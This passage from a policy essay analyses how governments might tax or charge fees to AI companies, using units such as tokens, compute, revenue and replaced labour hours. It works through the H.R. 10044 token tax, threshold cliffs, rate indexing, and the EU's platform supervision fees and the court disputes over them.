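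The AI Act uses a much lower number, presuming that a model has a high impact on the EU's market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Market impact is one of the criteria the Commission can consider when it designates a model as a systemic risk even though its training compute is below the threshold.

User numbers are a reasonable guide to a service's reach. A false answer about how to vote matters more if 50 million people might see it, and a failure is more disruptive if 10,000 businesses rely on the service. But user numbers are a poor guide to what agents do. OpenAI's 10,000 Navier–Stokes agents had no outside users, and a person who asks one question a month counts the same as one who runs agents all day. A developer may also not know how many people use its model through other companies' apps.

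The EU charges large platforms an annual supervision fee that depends on their user numbers but can't exceed 0.05% of worldwide profit. The cap makes the user count matter less, because a platform with 100 million users and no profit pays nothing. Meta and TikTok challenged the way the Commission counted users. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions setting their fees because the Commission had adopted the counting method through the wrong legal procedure, but it let the fees stand temporarily.

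### Examine them or charge them

Many supporters of thresholds think a meter should be used only to choose which companies the government examines. The meter can then be fairly crude, because the examination corrects some of its errors. Failing to examine a dangerous company is much worse than examining a harmless one, which loses some time and money, so the threshold should be low enough to catch some harmless companies.

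Faivre and Cen argue that a tax can reduce harm directly by making companies pay the costs they impose on others. Tax offices already have auditors and legal powers, and in the United States a tax bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, while most other laws need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Faivre and Cen see taxes as a complement to other rules, and doubt that taxes suit harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

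A tax works best against harmful uses that earn very little each time. In a 2008 study, University of California researchers took over part of a spam network and tracked almost 350 million emails advertising a fake pharmacy. The emails led to 28 attempted purchases, worth about $2,700. If a spammer had a model write each email individually, at 300 tokens apiece, the emails would take 105 billion tokens and cost about $1,050 at 1 cent per million tokens, so the spam could still be profitable. A tax of 50 cents per million tokens would add $52,500 and make the spam unprofitable, unless the spammer ran an untaxed model on its own machines or sent everyone the same email.

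The same tax would not deter an attack with a large payoff. If a criminal used an agent to break into a company's billing system and expected to steal $100,000, the tax on the 2.22 million tokens used would be $1.11. A tax high enough to deter the attack would have to be around $45,000 per million tokens, which would end nearly all ordinary use. For this kind of risk, it makes more sense to check what the model can do and who has access to it.

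A general tax might still reduce dangerous capability by slowing investment in AI, but nobody knows what rate would be needed. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that a limit on quantity is usually better than a tax when officials are unsure how firms will respond to a price and damage rises steeply beyond some point. That favours limits for the most dangerous models, provided officials can find a quantity that follows the danger, which compute and perplexity each do only partly.

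A tax on use can also make AI less safe, because companies use AI to supervise AI. Anthropic had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts to look for incidents. If each transcript had 20,000 tokens, a tax of 50 cents per million tokens would have added $92,000 to the cost of the review. A company could reduce its tax by checking fewer transcripts, which would lower its declared use but raise its risk.

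Exempting safety work would remove that incentive, but companies would then try to classify other work as safety. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) face the same difficulty in their plan to limit the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. They would exempt some narrow safety work, but in doubtful cases they would rather count work that turns out to be harmless than miss work that speeds up AI.

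## Combining units, thresholds and rates

Even a unit that tracks the right risk may not work for long, because the same job can need much less computing a year later. Suppose an AI provider processes 10¹⁵ tokens in a year, all for agents, and sells them at $2 per million. Each token takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, each agent processes 50 tokens a second, and the work replaces 300 million hours of human labour. In year two the provider does the same work with 20% fewer tokens, half the FLOP per token, twice the speed and half the price per token.

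A government could set any of these five levies to collect $60 million in year one:

| Levy | Year one reading | Year two reading | Collected in year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 cents per 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $24 million |
| 6 cents per million tokens | 10¹⁵ tokens | 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens | $48 million |
| 1.08 cents per agent-hour | 5.6 billion agent-hours | 2.2 billion agent-hours | $24 million |
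| 3% of revenue | $2 billion | $0.8 billion | $24 million |
| 20 cents per human hour replaced | 300 million hours | 300 million hours | $60 million |

The levies on compute, agent-hours and revenue each fall by 60%, because the provider uses 20% fewer tokens and each token requires half the arithmetic and half the time, and brings in half the revenue (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4). The token levy falls by only 20%, since it depends only on the number of tokens. The levy on human hours doesn't fall, but somebody has to estimate those hours.

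Keeping the government's receipts steady puts a heavier burden on the provider. In year two the token levy takes 6% of sales instead of 3%, and the levy on human hours takes 7.5%. That may be reasonable if the aim is to replace lost payroll tax, since that loss hasn't shrunk, but it is harder to justify if the aim is to take a fixed share of what AI companies earn.

Lower prices would probably also bring in new work. If customers ordered 2.5 times as much in year two, the levies on compute, agent-hours and revenue would again collect $60 million. The token levy would collect $120 million, and the levy on human hours would collect $150 million if the new work replaced people at the same rate.

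Licences have a similar problem. If a licence were compulsory above 10²⁶ FLOP of use a year, or above $1 billion of revenue, the provider would need one in year one but not in year two, even though it did the same work in both years.

### Tokens or receipts, whichever is higher

A legislature can guard against a shrinking count by using two units and charging whichever gives the larger bill. The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), or H.R. 10044, does this. Representative Greg Casar introduced it in August, and it went to two House committees. According to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, the annual tax would cover companies that develop foundation models (large general-purpose models), sell access to them or modify them. Some research and nonprofit uses would be exempt. A company would owe the larger of these two amounts:

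2% × fair market value of the tokens it processes

3% × (payments for its AI services + certain transactions with related companies)

The token calculation gives the higher tax only when the tokens are worth more than 1.5 times the receipts, because the rate is 2% on token value and 3% on receipts. If the example provider sells all its tokens at market value, it owes $60 million on receipts in year one, compared with $40 million on tokens. In year two it owes $24 million on receipts, compared with $16 million on tokens. So although the bill's official purpose is to tax "artificial intelligence token usage", this provider would pay a 3% revenue tax, and the amount would still fall by 60% in year two.

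The result is different for a company that gives much of its AI away or uses it internally. Suppose its tokens are worth $2 billion in total:

| Share of tokens sold | 3% of receipts | 2% of token value | Tax owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $60 million | $40 million | $60 million |
| Two thirds | $40 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Half | $30 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| A tenth | $6 million | $40 million | $40 million |

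This only works if the law counts tokens that nobody buys. PolicyRisk refers to tokens "processed", which would include them. But *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, refers to the tokens that companies "sell". If only sold tokens counted, the token calculation would matter only for companies that sold their tokens at more than a third below market value, and it would not cover free chatbots.

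In a New York Times interview reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*, Casar gives a different reason for having two calculations, saying they stop companies "gaming the system by rapidly changing the definition of a token". That is a real danger for a per-unit charge like Mark Cuban's, but much less of one for a percentage of value. If a provider changes its tokenizer so that each token holds twice as much text, it processes half as many tokens, each worth about twice as much, so a percentage tax stays about the same.

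A company has more to gain by arguing about what the tokens are worth. Fair market value usually means the price a willing and informed buyer and seller would agree on. Suppose a customer pays $20 a month for a coding assistant and uses tokens that would cost $200 at the provider's list price. The tax office could value the tokens at $200 and claim $4, a fifth of the subscription price. The provider could reply that thousands of willing customers pay $20 for the same thing. If that argument succeeded, the tokens would be valued at $20 and the tax would be 60 cents, the amount given by the receipts calculation. Receipts can also need valuing when a company sells AI as part of a package or to its own affiliate.

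### When the deployer pays

An open-weight model may have no provider to tax. Casar's office says the company deploying such a model would pay instead, but only if it uses the model "to reduce workforce costs".

This avoids estimating exactly how many hours the AI replaced, but the tax office would still need to establish why the company used it. A company could argue that it wanted faster answers and that the smaller workforce was a side effect. If cutting one job triggered the tax on all the company's tokens, two companies with nearly identical staffing could also face very different bills.

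The tax at stake might be too small to justify a dispute. Suppose the rule covers the call centre whose AI answers a million queries a year and replaces $1.2 million of wages. At 20,000 tokens per query, the AI processes 20 billion tokens a year. An inexpensive open-weight model might cost 5 cents per million tokens, so the tokens would be worth $1,000 and the tax would be $20. Even at $2 per million, the tax would be $800. Investigating the company's motives would cost far more than that.

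### A rate tied to unemployment

The 2% and 3% rates would apply while U-4 was 5% or lower. U-4 is an American measure of unemployment that includes people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none for them. Above 5%, both rates would rise under formulas in the bill. All the money would go to a new federal agency, the Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to create jobs in areas such as childcare and construction.

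Casar argues that a direct tax on AI would "grow as unemployment grows". The example provider is a counterexample, since its tax falls by 60% even though it replaces the same 300 million hours in both years. A rising rate could make up the difference, but it would have to reach 7.5% to collect $60 million in year two. The rate might not rise if AI replaced clerks while hospitals and builders were hiring, because overall unemployment might stay below 5%.

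Conversely, if a banking crisis pushed unemployment to 8%, AI companies would face higher rates for job losses they hadn't caused, possibly while their own sales were falling. PolicyRisk notes that the Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, but an ordinary recession might not qualify. Supporters could reasonably answer that the programme is for unemployed people, who need work regardless of why they lost their jobs.

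The computer scientist Serena Booth, who supports the bill, expects the tax to raise little if AI doesn't replace millions of workers. That doesn't quite follow, because the 3% rate applies even when nearly everyone has a job. If AI made workers more productive without displacing them and taxable receipts reached $100 billion, the tax would still raise $3 billion.

### Cliffs and exempt slices

Any threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it, and economists call the resulting cluster bunching. British businesses, for example, must register for value-added tax when their annual sales pass £90,000. Researchers have found far more businesses reporting sales just below the registration threshold than just above it. Some turn down work to stay below it, and others probably don't declare all their sales.

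The strength of the temptation depends on what happens at the threshold. Suppose a 3% levy starts at $500 million of revenue and then applies to all revenue. A company that reaches $500 million goes from owing nothing to owing $15 million, a jump called a cliff. If the company keeps 30 cents of each extra dollar as profit before the levy, it would need more than about $556 million of revenue to be better off than it was just below the threshold.

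The alternative is an exempt slice, which means the levy applies only to revenue above $500 million. A company that grew from $500 million to $510 million would make an extra $3 million in profit and pay $300,000 of it in tax, so the levy would give it no reason to stop growing. The UK's digital services tax uses both kinds of threshold.

However, an exempt slice makes the government's income less steady. If the first $500 million were exempt, a 4% rate would collect $60 million from the example provider in year one and $12 million in year two. That is a fall of 80%, compared with 60% without the exemption.

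Some obligations, such as submitting a model for testing, either apply to a company in full or don't apply at all. A government can limit how much a company's duties increase at any one threshold by requiring registration at a low threshold, yearly reports at a higher one and outside tests above that. Companies then have little reason to try to stay below any particular threshold.

Senator Bernie Sanders' proposed one-time 50% tax could create an unusually large jump in the tax owed at its threshold. Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity* reports that the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would require companies with more than $200 million in gross receipts from AI to pay the tax in shares. If the tax took half of a company's value, a start-up worth $4 billion could avoid giving up $2 billion of shares by keeping its AI receipts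 at $199 million until the assessment date.

Companies can also split up to avoid the tax. If the first $500 million of revenue is exempt, the example provider could divide itself into four companies with revenue of $500 million each and owe nothing. Treating a corporate group as one taxpayer prevents most of this, but some cases remain difficult, such as a joint venture that two partners own equally and neither controls.

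### Two tests at once

A rule can also combine units to decide whom it covers. For companies that develop or sell AI models, Sanders' bill applies the $200 million test and also counts a model only if its training used more computing than a threshold that the commerce secretary would adjust every year. California's heaviest safety duties apply only to companies that exceed both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold.

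Changing "and" to "or" would cover very different companies. With thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP of training and $500 million of revenue, the results would be:

| Company | Must pass both | Must pass either |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP and earns $2 billion | covered | covered |
| Trains the same model and sells nothing | not covered | covered |
| Earns $2 billion reselling other companies' models | not covered | covered |
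| Adapts a small model and earns $5 million | not covered | not covered |

Requiring both makes sense for a levy, because a laboratory without sales may have no income from which to pay. It makes less sense for safety duties, since the laboratory's model could be dangerous before anyone buys it. An "or" rule would cover that laboratory, but it would also cover a reseller that may know little about how the models work. Lawmakers could require the laboratory to test its models and the reseller to keep customer records.

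An "and" rule is easier to avoid than an "or" rule, because a company only has to get below one threshold rather than both. H.R. 10044 is similar to an "or" rule in this respect, because a company must reduce both its token value and its receipts to lower its tax substantially. But an overestimate of either figure can raise the company's tax, even if the other is accurate.

### Keeping the rate up to date

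The effect of a fixed charge per unit gradually drifts from what lawmakers intended. The US federal petrol tax has been 18.4 cents a gallon since 1993, and inflation has since wiped out more than half its value. Many governments prevent this by indexing charges, or adjusting them automatically in line with a published figure such as a consumer price index.

AI is harder because an adjustment for inflation of 2% or 3% does little when the price of a token halves in a year. The government also has to decide what it wants to keep constant. The rates below would apply to the example provider in year two, depending on whether the aim is to collect the same $60 million for the same work or to keep taking 3% of sales:

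| Unit | Rate in year one | Same money in year two | Same share of sales in year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ FLOP | 30 cents | 75 cents | 30 cents |
| Million tokens | 6 cents | 7.5 cents | 3 cents |
| Agent-hour | 1.08 cents | 2.7 cents | 1.08 cents |
| Revenue | 3% | 7.5% | 3% |
| Human hour replaced | 20 cents | 20 cents | 8 cents |

The token rate has to rise by a quarter to collect the same amount, but fall by half to take the same share of sales. A law that required officials to adjust the rate "for technological progress" would therefore leave them to decide whether to raise or lower it.

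Indexing a token charge to token prices makes it close to a revenue levy, but with a delay. Suppose prices halve every year and officials set each year's charge at 3% of the previous year's price. The charge would then be 6% of the current price when companies pay it. Updating it every quarter would reduce that to about 3.6%, but customers on annual contracts would face four rate changes.

Officials would also have to choose which prices to follow. An average across all sales can rise when customers switch to better models, even if every model gets cheaper. Statisticians avoid a similar problem in consumer prices by pricing a fixed basket of goods. For an AI index, officials could price a fixed set of tasks, such as the invoice repair, each quarter. The basket would soon be out of date, though, because companies would start buying AI for jobs that weren't in it.

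An index should track efficiency across the industry rather than at each company. If a provider's tax rate per FLOP rose whenever it found a way to use fewer FLOP, becoming more efficient would not lower its tax. With an industry index, a provider that improves faster than its rivals still pays less than they do for the same work.

### Europe's fee on large platforms

A regulator that only needs to cover its costs can avoid indexing by fixing the total and dividing it. The European Union pays for supervising large online platforms and search engines this way. Under rules the European Commission adopted in 2023, officials estimate next year's costs, divide them by the number of services, and adjust each share for the service's number of EU users and days under supervision. Then they apply the cap of 0.05% of the provider's worldwide profit.

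H.R. 10044 takes the higher of two amounts, while the EU takes the lower. Suppose supervision costs €45 million and three companies run one service each for the whole year:

| Company | EU users | Share by users | Worldwide profit | Cap | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 million | €5 million | €20 billion | €10 million | €5 million |
| B | 100 million | €10 million | none | €0 | €0 |
| C | 300 million | €30 million | €40 billion | €20 million | €20 million |

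The fees come to €25 million, which is €20 million too little. Company B makes no profit and C has reached its cap, so officials could move the shortfall only to A. If they moved as much as possible, A's fee would double to €10 million and the Commission would still be €15 million short. Meta complained about a similar problem in 2024, arguing that companies with losses paid nothing and left others to pay a disproportionate amount.

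The fees are small for companies of this size. The Commission charged €58.2 million in total in 2024, according to europe.pub. Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025) reports that Meta expected to pay €11 million for that year. That equals the cap for a company with €22 billion in profit.

The cap matters more for AI companies. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026, which makes it subject to the annual fee. But Ramzanali notes that OpenAI was still not profitable in October. If it makes a loss in the year that determines its cap, its fee will be zero, however many Europeans use ChatGPT. A minimum fee would solve this, but it would mean charging a company that is losing money.

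### The fight over counting users

Meta's and TikTok's lawsuits concerned the fee for 2023. The Commission had difficulty comparing platforms' figures because platforms used different counting methods and some treated their figures as confidential. It therefore applied one method to every platform, using estimates from two data companies, Sensor Tower and Similarweb. TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the platforms' own reported numbers.

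In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the EU's General Court accepted that the Commission could use a common method. To divide a fee, officials need to know how large each service is relative to the others, so an error that inflates every count by the same proportion doesn't change any service's share. The Commission lost because it had attached the method to each company's bill. The court held that such an important part of the calculation belonged in a delegated act, a type of regulation. The Commission must consult national experts on a delegated act, and the European Parliament and member states' governments can object to it.

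After the rulings became final, the Commission had up to 12 months to adopt the method properly, and the fees remained in effect in the meantime (Court of Justice of the European Union, press release, *Digital Services Act*, 2025). TikTok's lawyers had also challenged the accuracy of the estimates, but the judges did not decide whether outside data give a fair count (Tar and Newman, *Meta, TikTok win on DSA fees; EU judges leave methodology dispute unresolved*, 2025).

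Nearly a year later, the disputes were still going on. Brandstätter (2026) reports in *EU platform user-counting rules create legal uncertainty beyond Big Tech* that smaller services might not know whether they had passed the threshold of 45 million users. An error matters much more for them than for Meta, because a service with 44 million users would face the strictest rules if an estimate 5% too high put its count at 46.2 million. A rough estimate can therefore be good enough for dividing a bill among companies that are clearly above a threshold, but not for deciding which companies are above it.

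An AI regulator could face the same kind of lawsuit over a token count or an estimate of replaced hours. H.R. 10044 would leave the Treasury to write the detailed rules with the commerce and labour departments. Those rules would decide much of the tax, so the Treasury would be safer settling the counting method in a formal regulation before it sends the first tax bill.

### Sharing the cost of an AI regulator

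New York's office for overseeing the most powerful AI models is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, which recovers its costs from the banks, insurers and other firms it supervises. If the department bills large AI developers the same way, it will have to choose how to divide the cost among a few companies.

Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and supervises five developers with combined revenue of $100 billion. Equal shares would be $2 million each, which is 0.4% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million but 0.004% for one that earns $50 billion. If the office split the cost in proportion to revenue, those two developers would pay $50,000 and $5 million. The smaller developer's model might take just as long to examine as the larger one's, so a fair compromise could be to split half the cost equally and half by revenue. The two would then pay about $1 million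 and $3.5 million.

Dividing a fixed sum also removes the need to predict how efficient AI will become. If an industry processes 10¹⁶ tokens a year, a $10 million budget requires a rate of a tenth of a cent per million tokens, and the example provider pays $1 million for its 10¹⁵ tokens. If every company then uses 20% fewer tokens, the rate rises to an eighth of a cent and the provider still pays $1 million.

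A provider can still gain by hiding its use. If it concealed half its tokens, its fee would fall from $1 million to about $526,000, and its rivals would pay the other $474,000. They would have good reason to complain to the regulator, but they couldn't see the provider's logs.
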